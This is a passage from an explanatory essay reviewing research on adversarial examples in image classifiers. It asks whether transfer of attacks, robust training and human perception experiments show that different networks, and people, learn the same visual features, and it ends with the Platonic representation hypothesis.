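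If this explanation is right, transfer is evidence that models learn the same things as each other because they share data, as Betker would expect. It is not evidence that people learn those things too. Training that rewards only accuracy does not favor a visible ear over an invisible texture that predicts the label equally well. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon", because the line between robust and non-robust features depends on which changes people consider small. They think that getting networks to use the same features as people will require building human assumptions into the training.

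#### Weaknesses that belong to one network

Not every adversarial example relies on a shared pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a way to make examples that almost never transfer. Besides the network under attack, $f$, he trained ten more networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ with the same architecture and different random starts. He then looked for a small change that minimises

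$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y),$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $t$ the attacker's label and $y$ the correct one. The change has to push $f$ towards the wrong label while the other ten networks keep giving the right one. Nakkiran tested the results on newly trained networks that had played no part in the attack. He also repeated the relabelling experiment, with a rule that moved every label on by one category. The figures below are for a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

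| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the attacker's label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| New network gives the attacker's label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelled training: correct answers on ordinary photographs | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After relabelled training: answers one category too far on | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to match the visible content of the pictures with the wrong labels, and learned nothing from the alterations. Even with the standard attack, the new network followed the visible content more often than the hidden patterns under this limit on the size of the alterations. When Nakkiran instead limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, the network followed the hidden patterns slightly more often, with 33.2% of its answers correct and 27.3% one category too far on.

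He also built a task that, he argues, contains no non-robust features. The pictures are entirely black or entirely white, with a little random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule separates black from white and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a network was trained until it had memorised nearly all of its 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping after a single pass through the data gave a robust classifier, so the weakness in this case came from fitting errors in the data too closely.

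In a published reply, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also thought Nakkiran's result strengthened the link between features and transfer, because the examples from which a new network learned nothing also didn't transfer. This seems right. Only the adversarial examples that transfer suggest that networks have something in common. The existence of adversarial examples alone is not evidence of convergence, because some are specific to a single network.

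#### Training with and without labels

All of these networks learned from labelled photographs. If non-robust features are properties of the photographs themselves, a network trained on the same photographs in another way should find those features too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared labelled classification with contrastive learning, masked prediction and diffusion, in which a network learns to remove random noise added to images.

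Researchers built one set of images containing mainly the non-robust features of a classifier trained on labels, and another containing mainly the features of a robust classifier. They trained a network on each set with each of several methods, including training on labels and diffusion. They then added a linear classifier on top and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the robust features kept at least 79% of normal accuracy under every method, while those trained on the non-robust features kept as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, networks trained on the non-robust features kept 64.5% of normal accuracy when trained on labels and 14.1% when trained by diffusion.

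Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training paradigms, even when a label-trained network and a contrastive one had the same ResNet design. Changing an image to raise the classification loss did little to raise the contrastive loss, and vice versa. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one paradigm, and that the paradigm affects transfer much more than the architecture does.

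In Hwang and colleagues' comparison of 69 architectures, by contrast, changing the architecture reduced transfer more than changing the training did. But the later study compared only convolutional architectures (ResNet, DenseNet and Inception), whereas Hwang and colleagues found the largest differences between convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers. The later study also changed the training more than most such comparisons do, since its networks learned their features without labels and used labels only for the final linear layer. The two studies used different images and attacks too, so their results can't settle which factor matters more in general. Both studies found that transfer falls when either the architecture or the training changes enough.

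That is a problem for the idea that any capable learner will extract the same patterns from the same data. The non-robust features that made transfer look like convergence are partly products of training on labels. The features that remained useful under all four methods were the robust ones, which tend to look like recognisable parts of objects. If very different learners do all find some of the same visual features, this result suggests that those features are closer to what people see than to the noise-like patterns behind most adversarial examples.

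### The same function with different insides

Even perfect transfer would be compatible with great differences inside the networks. Gupta and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Let a network first compute an internal code $\phi(x)$ for the input and then a score $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. Build another network by transforming the code with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusting the weights to compensate:

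$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w.$$

The new network gives the same score to every possible input, because

$$\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w^{\top} Q\, Q^{-1} \phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

An altered image is just another input, so any change to it affects both networks in exactly the same way, and input attacks therefore transfer perfectly.

An attack on the internal activity works differently. Suppose the attacker leaves the image alone and adds $\delta$ directly to the internal code. The original network's score changes by $w \cdot \delta$, while the other network's score changes by

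$$\tilde w \cdot \delta = w \cdot (Q\delta).$$

The two changes are equal only if $Q$ happens to leave this product unchanged.

Let the weights be $w = (3, 4)$, and let an image have the internal code (2, 1), so its score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The most harmful internal change of length 1 points in the direction of $w$, so it is (0.6, 0.8), and it changes the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Now let $Q$ be a clockwise rotation by 90 degrees. The rebuilt network has the code (1, −2) and the weights (4, −3), so the score is still 4 × 1 + (−3) × (−2) = 10. Adding the same (0.6, 0.8) to its code changes the score by 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, even though the two networks give every image the same score.

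A 90-degree rotation is an extreme case in two dimensions, but in a large network almost any random rotation has nearly the same effect. With 512 internal units, the change moves the rebuilt network's score on average only about 3.5% as far as it moves the original's, by the same formula that gave 0.014 for random directions among pixels. Half the time it moves the score in the opposite direction.

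Gupta and colleagues also tested the idea on real classifiers. They trained ten ResNet18 networks to about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, identical except for their random initial weights. They then took 20 images from one category and looked for a single change that would make the networks assign all of them to another chosen category. In some runs they applied the change to the pixels, and in others to the activity at one of several internal layers. They optimised the change against one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested it on others.

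The pixel changes worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that weren't used to make them. The changes to internal activity worked on the attacked networks but were much less successful on others. Making the changes larger or optimising them against more networks didn't help. Changes at the earliest layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because networks have diverged less at that stage. Networks that differed only in their random start had incompatible internal codes.

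One might object that a rotation is a trivial difference, because Moschella and colleagues could remove it when they joined halves of different networks. Gupta and colleagues' two networks would then have the same representation in different coordinates. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than rotations.

But the half of the proof about input attacks doesn't depend on the rotation. Any two systems that compute the same function will respond identically to an altered input, however they compute it. If a digit in a problem is changed, a calculator that does long multiplication and one that looks up every answer in a table will still give the same answer as each other. Transfer is therefore evidence that two networks compute similar functions near the images tested, but it can't show that they have similar mechanisms.

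Attacks on internal activity are a better test of whether models have similar internal representations, because they transfer only if those representations align. Gupta and colleagues found that such attacks transferred better between language models with similar representations.

### Robust networks

If non-robust features are shortcuts that vary with architecture and training, removing them might leave what networks have in common. In 2022, Haydn Jones and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the "modified universality hypothesis", which holds that robust networks learn similar representations whatever their architecture, random initialization and training settings. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) reports that the evidence came from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, where robust networks were highly similar in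 both the features they used and the representations they produced, while ordinary networks weren't.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) shows how comparing networks on ordinary photographs can miss this difference. The researchers altered random noise until one network's internal activity was nearly the same as for a real photograph. They then tested whether a second network also responded similarly to the two images, which shows whether both networks are insensitive to the same changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity for two ResNet18 networks with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 was 0.61 in one direction and 0.56 in the other, compared with 0.93 and 0.94 for two networks with adversarial training. When the researchers compared responses to ordinary photographs instead, the pair with ordinary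 training scored 0.97 and the pair with adversarial training 0.94, so the first pair looked at least as similar.

When Nanda and colleagues chose the altered images specifically to make the two networks differ, the similarity scores for both pairs fell below 0.1. Adversarial training made the networks agree about typical images of this kind, but they still differed on many others.

Klabunde and colleagues tested the hypothesis more widely, using four measures of similarity and three collections of photographs. On the full ImageNet, representations became more alike as networks became more robust, by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-category part of ImageNet, three of the four measures showed no significant trend for ordinary photographs, so the earlier result seems to depend partly on the dataset. For images altered to contain mainly the features that one network uses, the similarity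 between networks increased with robustness on all three collections.

The networks' answers gave a less favourable result, because the networks agreed less often as their robustness increased. If robust networks were nearly interchangeable, they should usually put the same photograph in the same category. Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary photographs, which gives them more ways to disagree, but this can't be the whole explanation. Klabunde and colleagues took the most robust ImageNet networks and replaced each one's last layer, which turns the internal code into an answer, with a new layer trained on the same data. The new versions agreed with each other more often than the originals did, even though they were less accurate. The researchers suggest that the original last layers had too little time to settle, because the earlier layers may have become similar only late in training.

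So robust networks can have similar representations and still give different answers. Gupta and colleagues' rotated networks give identical answers even though their representations don't match, so neither kind of similarity implies the other.

#### Slightly robust networks

Experiments with targeted transfer suggest that a little robustness exposes more shared features than a lot of robustness does. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made targeted adversarial examples for versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training. They tested the examples on ordinary networks, including transformers and CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs had its own target label, and no pixel value changed by more than 16 levels out of 255. The figures show how often the target network gave the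 attacker's label.

| ResNet-50 used as source | VGG16 | ResNet50V2 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0% | 15.3% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Slightly robust (training budget 0.1) | 78.8% | 64.5% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| More robust (training budget 1) | 62.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Targeted examples made with an ordinary source network almost never worked on the transformer or CLIP, which fits the low transfer other researchers found between architectures and paradigms. When the source was slightly robust, a third worked on the transformer. Attacks on convolutional targets worked best with a less robust source than attacks on CLIP did, and success fell again when the source became very robust. Springer and colleagues think that a very robust network doesn't use many of the features that ordinary networks rely on, so attacks made with it don't change those features.

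They also checked whether the target networks' internal activity changed in the intended way. They altered each photograph until the source network's internal code for it resembled the source's code for an unrelated photograph, then compared the target's codes for the altered and unrelated photographs. With an ordinary source, the average cosine between the target's codes was 0.33 in VGG16 and 0.07 in the transformer. With a source trained at a budget of 0.1, the averages were 0.53 and 0.20, and at a budget of 5 they were 0.33 and 0.09.

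Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks don't necessarily have many features in common, even when their architectures are similar. Mistakes may transfer between them because they share a few very vulnerable features. If so, untargeted attacks can transfer at a high rate between networks that have learned little in common, and the high rates between convolutional networks are weaker evidence for convergence than they seem. A slightly robust network, however, had features in common with every network in the study. One possible explanation is that ordinary networks combine widely shared features with many fragile ones of their own. Attacks on them change the fragile features because those are the easiest to change. After a little adversarial training, this no longer works, so the attack has to change features that other networks also use. ResNet-50 was the only ImageNet source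 network, so other architectures might not give the same result.

This is some of the best evidence from transfer that networks of different designs learn the same things. But the similarity doesn't come from scale or accuracy alone. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes below a limit, and researchers set that limit with human vision in mind. In the example with two measurements, a classifier that must withstand changes of 0.2 has to rely on the visible measurement instead of the one that is right 99.9% of the time. Every robust network faces a similar constraint, whatever its architecture, and this may be why robust networks resemble each other.

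The training procedure seems to impose the constraint. Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on images containing only robust features produces a fairly robust classifier. But when Li and colleagues trained a contrastive network on such images and tested it with a stronger attack, it classified only 0.23% of the attacked images correctly. Adversarial training also usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary photographs. A company that competes only on accuracy would therefore have little reason to use it, so better performance won't necessarily bring this kind of convergence.

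## Whether the same perturbations affect people

Adversarial examples would transfer between networks whether or not people use the features that networks share, so transfer can't show whether the convergence or the divergence view is right. Experiments on people are a better test, because if people do use those features, an altered image that misleads networks should also mislead people, or at least shift their judgments in the same direction.

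These experiments are hard to design. An attacker needs gradients, and nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so researchers make the images with networks and test whether they also affect people. People also recognise a cat in a photograph so easily that a perturbation towards "dog" might influence them slightly without changing their answers. Some researchers have dealt with this by showing the images very briefly, and others by asking questions that the visible content can't answer.

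### Brief viewing

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They altered each picture until ten convolutional networks all put it in the other category of its pair, because a change that misleads many networks is more likely to mislead a new one. The changes shifted pixels by as much as 32 brightness levels out of 255, two to four times the usual limit and enough for people to see.

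The researchers also added a first layer to the networks to approximate human vision. It blurred each part of the picture according to its distance from the centre, based on measurements of macaque vision and on how far the participants sat from the screen. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so without the blurring, such detail in the corner of a picture could mislead a network but be invisible to someone looking at the middle.

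Thirty-eight people took part. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns, and the participant pressed one of two buttons. With so little time, people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect can show up in their accuracy. The brain also has little time to send signals from later visual areas back to earlier ones, something these networks can't do.

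Any visible noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so extra mistakes alone would prove little. In one control, the researchers turned each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped pattern is just as strong, but it no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of two networks that had played no part in the attack on at most 1.5% of pictures. In another test, participants saw something from neither category, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". Poor image quality wouldn't favour either answer.

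In this test, people chose the attacker's category more often than chance for all three pairs. They also made more mistakes with the aimed changes than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same data and estimates the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. The attacks succeeded on the two outside networks 57% to 89% of the time. The effect on people wasn't universal. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the aimed changes than with the flipped ones, compared with about half expected by chance.

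The aimed changes may have caused some of the extra mistakes by covering up the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to sort the cats and dogs, the participants still got 13.5% of the pictures with aimed changes wrong, compared with 8.9% of those with flipped changes. Covered-up details can't explain the choices people made about aeroplanes, so the attack did push people towards particular categories.

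### Unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran experiments with smaller changes. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, which stayed on the screen until the person chose one. In the most informative experiment, for example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to say which copy looked more like a cat and, in other rounds, which looked more like a truck. Both copies plainly show an omelette, so the visible content doesn't help them choose.

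No pixel value changed by more than 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, depending on the trial. Participants used their own computers, so the changes had to work on different screens and at different distances. The researchers therefore looked for the altered picture $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

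where $t$ is a random rotation, shift or rescaling and $P$ is the combined probability from a group of networks. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place does badly on this average.

Nearly 1,200 people took part in three experiments of this kind. In every experiment and for every category, people more than half the time chose the copy that the networks scored higher for that category. The average bias was about 3 to 5 percentage points when, for example, one copy of a cat picture was changed to raise the networks' cat score and the other to lower it. It was about 5 to 7 points in the omelette experiment and when the second copy had the same pattern of changes reversed from left to right.

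Each design has a weakness. An attack that makes a cat more catlike may only sharpen the picture. The copies with aimed changes looked more distorted than those with reversed ones, although a control experiment suggested that people weren't choosing by distortion. The omelette question is strange, and people may interpret it in different ways. But people's answers about the same two omelettes depended on which category they were asked about, which a general preference for the sharper or odder copy couldn't explain.

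With changes of at most 2 levels, people in the omelette experiment chose the predicted copy 52% of the time. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. In a recorded talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, one of the researchers, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), put the human bias for changes this small at 2 to 3%. He also asked his audience which of two pictures looked more like a cat, and estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the predicted one. A bias of 2 to 3 points would produce only about 8 to 13% more hands. The picture may have been unusually effective, or people may have been influenced by their neighbours' hands.

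A person who could tell the copies apart on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest would also score 52%, which is the 4% plus half of the remaining 96%. By the same calculation, the network could tell them apart on about 71% of trials. Each participant completed 96 trials, so a rate of 52% means about two more choices in the predicted direction than guessing would give. The researchers found no sign that a few unusual pictures were responsible, so the perturbations probably influence choices very weakly across many pictures.

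Participants' biased choices between two pictures of omelettes don't mean that anyone mistook an omelette for a cat. Participants made few errors when they had to say what a single altered picture showed, even with changes of 16 levels.

People can notice a change without being misled by it. For example, someone can see that a bus is an odd colour and still call it a bus. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that have no limit on the change to each pixel. Three alter a picture's colours, and three use diffusion models to redraw parts of it. The study collected ratings from 346 people of how modified each picture looked. An attack counted as unnoticeable if its pictures scored within 0.2 points of real photographs on average, and none of the six met this threshold. These ratings are weak evidence of whether a change misleads people, and the smallest changes in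 the omelette experiment show that a change can bias people without being obvious.

### A shared bias without shared features

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They support this by comparing pictures made with convolutional networks and pictures made with transformers. Both kinds biased people in the predicted direction, at rates of 51.5% and 52.5% respectively, a difference small enough to be chance. Convolutional networks borrow several ideas from the visual system, whereas transformers came from work on language, so a similarity between the network's layout and the brain's can't be the main reason for the effect.

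When people had to choose between a picture made with a transformer and one made with a convolutional network, they clearly preferred the transformer's as an example of the intended category. The transformers' changes followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to prefer pictures whose changes had stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. People use edges to recognise things, so edges are a plausible candidate for a feature that both people and models use.

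The comparison suggests that what a system learns from natural images can matter more than its design, as Betker would expect. But people can be biased in the same direction as a network without using the same features.

The mushroom society's first networks call a death cap edible when the green tint is removed from its photograph. Suppose that removing the tint also makes the gills look very slightly browner, like those of an edible species. The forager then becomes a little more likely to answer "edible" when she has to guess. The change pushes her and the networks toward the same answer, even though she still judges by the gills and they judge by the tint.

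The geometry of transfer leads to the same conclusion, because a change aimed at one classifier has some effect on another if their weights overlap at all. If people behaved like the second classifier, a bias of two points would show only that the overlap isn't zero.

If people relied on the same features as the networks, and to the same extent, the pictures that affected the networks most should also have affected people most. Across Veerabadran and colleagues' three experiments, the correlation between a picture's effect on people and its effect on an outside network was between 0.13 and 0.29. This is lower than we would expect if the features were the same, but it's hard to interpret because, with such a small average effect, chance variation in people's answers would keep the correlation low in any case.

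People may also have adversarial examples of their own that attacks on networks can't find. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and others that small changes to an image can mislead any classifier, human or machine, that makes some mistakes on noisy images. The argument doesn't imply that the same changes will mislead both people and machines. Elsayed and colleagues left open whether people with unlimited time resist adversarial examples in general or only those made with networks that lack feedback connections.

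Perturbations may affect classifiers more than people partly because of how classifiers are trained. Veerabadran and colleagues note that people learn from much richer experience, use their vision for many purposes, represent scenes as separate objects in three dimensions, and have feedback connections throughout the visual cortex. They cite studies in which adding each of these to a network made it more robust. If they are right, future networks may be as hard to mislead as people are. Networks would then be more like people in one respect, but they could still rely on different features.

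### Guessing a network's label

Other experiments use pictures that look plainly strange to people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess how a network had labelled such pictures. Many were "fooling images", which are patterns evolved by computer until a network confidently classified them as an object. One was a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled a bagel.

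When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did so more often than chance. They also tended to prefer the network's first choice ("bagel") to its second ("pretzel"). In a harder version with 48 possible labels, Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. The figure was 90% when they asked people what each picture was, without mentioning a machine.

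Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that the share of participants who beat chance says little about how often they agree with the network. In the 48-label test, a participant counted as agreeing after matching the network on just 2 of the 48 pictures, and half of those who matched it on exactly one picture counted too. If people chose blindly, the number of matches $X$ would follow a binomial distribution with 48 tries and a probability of 1/48 each, so the share counted as agreeing would be

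$$P(X \ge 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X = 1) \approx 0.264 + 0.186 = 0.45.$$

So 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted. None of the 335 real participants in the two 48-label tests matched the network on half of the pictures or more. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results of all the experiments as the average share of pictures on which people and the network agreed:

| Pictures | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
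|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, guessing the network's | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images like television static | 8 pictures | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
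| Photographs with altered pixels in one corner | 2 labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface texture | 2 labels | 59.6% | 50% |

People still did better than chance, partly because some pictures did look like the category. One fooling image for "chainlink fence" shows a chainlink fence. For other pictures, people could rule out some labels by colour or shape without being able to identify the right one.

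Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation with ten pictures, including a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano. When the alternative labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, where chance was 25%. When the alternatives also fitted the picture, such as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%. The network assigned its own label more than 99% confidence even though these alternatives were among its thousand categories. People seem to have noticed some of the same colours and curves as the network, but not to have recognised the object as a volcano from them.

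Dujmović and colleagues chose the alternatives to make the task hard, so 28.5% is no better than 74% as a measure of typical agreement. Another of their experiments is stronger evidence against the idea that people and networks share concepts. If a network's concept of a penguin were like ours, every picture evolved to be classified as a penguin by the network should look at least a little like one to us. They took the most and least recognisable picture from each of ten categories. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most recognisable pictures and significantly below chance on the least recognisable.

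Zhou and Firestone suggest that the network's task makes the network seem stranger than it is. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, but a classifier has to choose a label from its list. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that people could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even in a forced choice, though they think the limits of human eyesight might be the reason. Veerabadran and colleagues' results suggest that small changes spread across a whole picture can have some effect on people, but far too little for them to identify the intended label.

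Zhou and Firestone also proposed that altered pictures should tend to look to people like the intended category if the changes are visible, work under varied conditions and transfer between networks, and if the networks recognise objects about as well as people do. Elsayed and colleagues saw a hint of this in a single picture of a cat, which looked more like a dog when they used more networks to alter it. But when Dujmović and colleagues tested fooling images that several networks labelled the same way, agreement between people and the networks was still low and varied widely between pictures. Transfer between networks is therefore not a reliable sign that people will see the same thing.

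### Robust networks and brain recordings

Changes made with adversarially trained (robust) networks may affect people much more. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Gaziv and others in which small changes made with ordinary networks had no effect on how people categorised pictures, while small changes made with robust networks disrupted their judgements significantly. The lack of effect with ordinary networks needn't contradict the omelette experiment, since a test in which people simply categorise pictures could easily miss a bias of two points.

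The second result is stronger evidence of shared features than a slight bias is, because the changes affect what people report seeing. But part of the similarity comes from the adversarial training, as it does when robust networks resemble each other. Gaziv and others' results show that a network can learn to rely on features that matter to people, but that it relies on them much less after ordinary training on photographs.

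The 2025 study looked for pictures that people disagree about. The researchers used a diffusion model to draw digits that one network classified as, say, a 3 and another as a 7. They collected 116,715 answers about 19,943 of these pictures from 246 people. For close to 80% of the pictures, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. An unmistakable 3 would also meet that standard, so this result alone doesn't show a close match between people and networks.

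Comparing uncertainty is more revealing. The researchers measured how much people disagreed about each digit and how uncertain a network was about it. For a VGG network, the correlation between the two was only 0.08 at first, but it rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers. The network could learn which digits people find ambiguous, but its original training had taught it almost nothing about that.

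Brain studies provide some evidence as well. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study by Han and others, in which the early visual cortex responded differently to adversarial changes than to random noise. This difference is necessary for adversarial changes to affect people's choices, but it doesn't show that they do. Veerabadran and colleagues also describe an experiment by L. Yuan and others (2020), who trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques, then used it to alter pictures towards a chosen category. One altered picture of a human face made the neurons respond as they would to a monkey's face, and the changes influenced both monkeys and people as predicted.

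These changes weren't subtle, and a person looking at the pictures could have guessed the intended answer. More importantly for the convergence argument, the researchers had trained the network to imitate the neurons. Their experiment shows that a good enough model of a visual system can be used to mislead that system, but not that a network trained on its own task would become such a model.

### Large changes that don't affect a network

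If people and networks used the same features, they would also be insensitive to the same changes. Most adversarial attacks can't test this, because they are designed to find small changes that alter a network's output. Researchers can instead search for large changes that leave the output the same.

One way to compare networks with people is to make model metamers, which are pictures that look different from a natural image but produce nearly the same activity at some layer of a network. Nanda and colleagues used them to compare networks with each other. If people's vision worked the same way as the network, they would see the same object in both pictures. Wei and colleagues describe work by Feather and others which found that networks systematically fail this test, and people often can't recognise the metamers at all.

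The difference may be less severe for simpler stages of vision. Elsayed and colleagues cite an experiment by Freeman and Simoncelli, who made metamers with a model similar to a convolutional network. People couldn't tell the metamers apart when they saw them briefly with their eyes fixed on one point. But the model was designed to imitate the ventral stream, a brain pathway that helps us recognise objects, so its resemblance to human vision didn't come from training on photographs.

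Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, looks for pictures that differ greatly from the original but keep their label. Borji's attack reverses the usual one. It sets a lower limit $\epsilon_\ell$ on the change from the original $x$ to the altered picture $x'$, and tries to keep the network's answer at the correct label $y$:

$$\|x' - x\|_2 \ge \epsilon_\ell \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y.$$

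On small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, the attack could turn a picture into coloured noise while the network still gave the correct label with almost complete confidence. The network's accuracy stayed at 100%, but a second network with a different architecture correctly classified only 48.5% of the most heavily altered pictures.

Borji uses the second network as a weak substitute for testing people. A pilot study with five people also found a gap between human and network accuracy, but the study was too small to show whether the particular pattern of changes mattered or only their size. Random noise of the same size lowered the second network's accuracy further than the attack did, to about 15%. The attack therefore isn't especially good at making pictures unrecognisable, but it does find large changes that have little effect on one network.

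Other networks ignore these changes less often as the pictures become more complex. A second network kept the original label about 97% of the time for handwritten digits, 36% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for larger photographs. With even bigger changes, the rate for the larger photographs fell to zero. So on realistic photographs, the changes a network ignores seem to be largely particular to that network, and networks differ from each other as well as from people.

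Adversarial training didn't protect against the attack. Borji found almost no correlation between a network's resistance to ordinary adversarial examples and its resistance to this attack. Training a network to ignore small changes, as people do, therefore doesn't make it respond to large changes that people easily notice.

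## Whether capable models represent the world alike, and as people do

Adversarial images target a network's weak points, so two networks could respond to them differently and still represent ordinary images in the same way. If the convergence view is right and general learners end up alike, more capable models should resemble each other more closely than weak ones do, and they should also come to resemble people.

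### Two measures of similarity

Two networks may have different numbers of internal units, so researchers usually compare how each network relates inputs to one another instead of comparing their internal representations directly.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks using a table for each, which shows how similar the network's codes are for every pair of inputs. It subtracts the averages and measures how closely the two tables correspond, from 0 to 1. Rotating a network's codes or multiplying them all by a constant doesn't affect the score. Because CKA counts every pair, a few large distinctions, such as animals versus vehicles, can dominate the score and hide differences in how the networks represent breeds of dog.

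The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores the overall layout. For each input $i$, it takes the $k$ inputs with the most similar codes in network A, does the same in network B, and counts the overlap:

$$m(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Here is an example with five items and $k=1$:

| Item | Nearest in a vision model | Nearest in a language model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
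| Husky | Wolf | Poodle | No |
| Wolf | Husky | Husky | Yes |
| Poodle | Husky | Husky | Yes |
| Car | Bus | Bus | Yes |
| Bus | Car | Car | Yes |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8, while random neighbours would give 0.25 on average. The score would be the same if one model put the dogs right next to the vehicles and the other put them far away. It also doesn't depend on whether the husky is slightly or much closer to the wolf than to the poodle.

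### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early study of this question, Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. Each copy classified close to 59% of test photographs correctly. They paired each unit in one copy with the unit in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so the copies shared many features, but each had learned some that no single unit in the other matched. Sometimes groups of units covered the same information even though the individual units didn't correspond.

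Those four networks were equally capable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) asks whether networks become more alike as they become more capable. It proposes that networks with different designs, training objectives and kinds of data are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner could infer what that world is like from either.

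Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, and tested each model's representations on 19 other visual tasks. Models that did well on more tasks were more alike in which photographs they represented as similar. But 61 of the 78 were ResNets, most of which had been trained on different collections of images, some synthetic. Many weak models may have differed from each other because their training images differed, whereas the strong ones had mostly been trained on large collections of natural photographs.

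The better-known experiment compares vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave each picture to a vision model and its caption to a language model. For each picture, they compared the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly with the ten whose captions the language model represented most similarly. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its matches agreed with those of the vision models. This is surprising, because the language models had learned only from text. But the highest score was 0.16, on a scale where chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement would give 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

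They suggest three causes of convergence:

- A representation that has to support many tasks must meet more constraints, so there are fewer that will do.
- Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.
- Deep networks prefer simple solutions, which narrows the choice among those that fit the data.

The argument from many tasks applies to people too, since we also use one brain for many purposes. The arguments from simplicity and network size give less reason to expect networks to resemble us. A preference for simplicity found only in deep networks would make them resemble each other without making them resemble us. A larger network that gets closer to the best representation will resemble a brain only if the brain is also close to it.

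Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. They consider contrastive learners that try to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. After successful training, the similarity between the codes for $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

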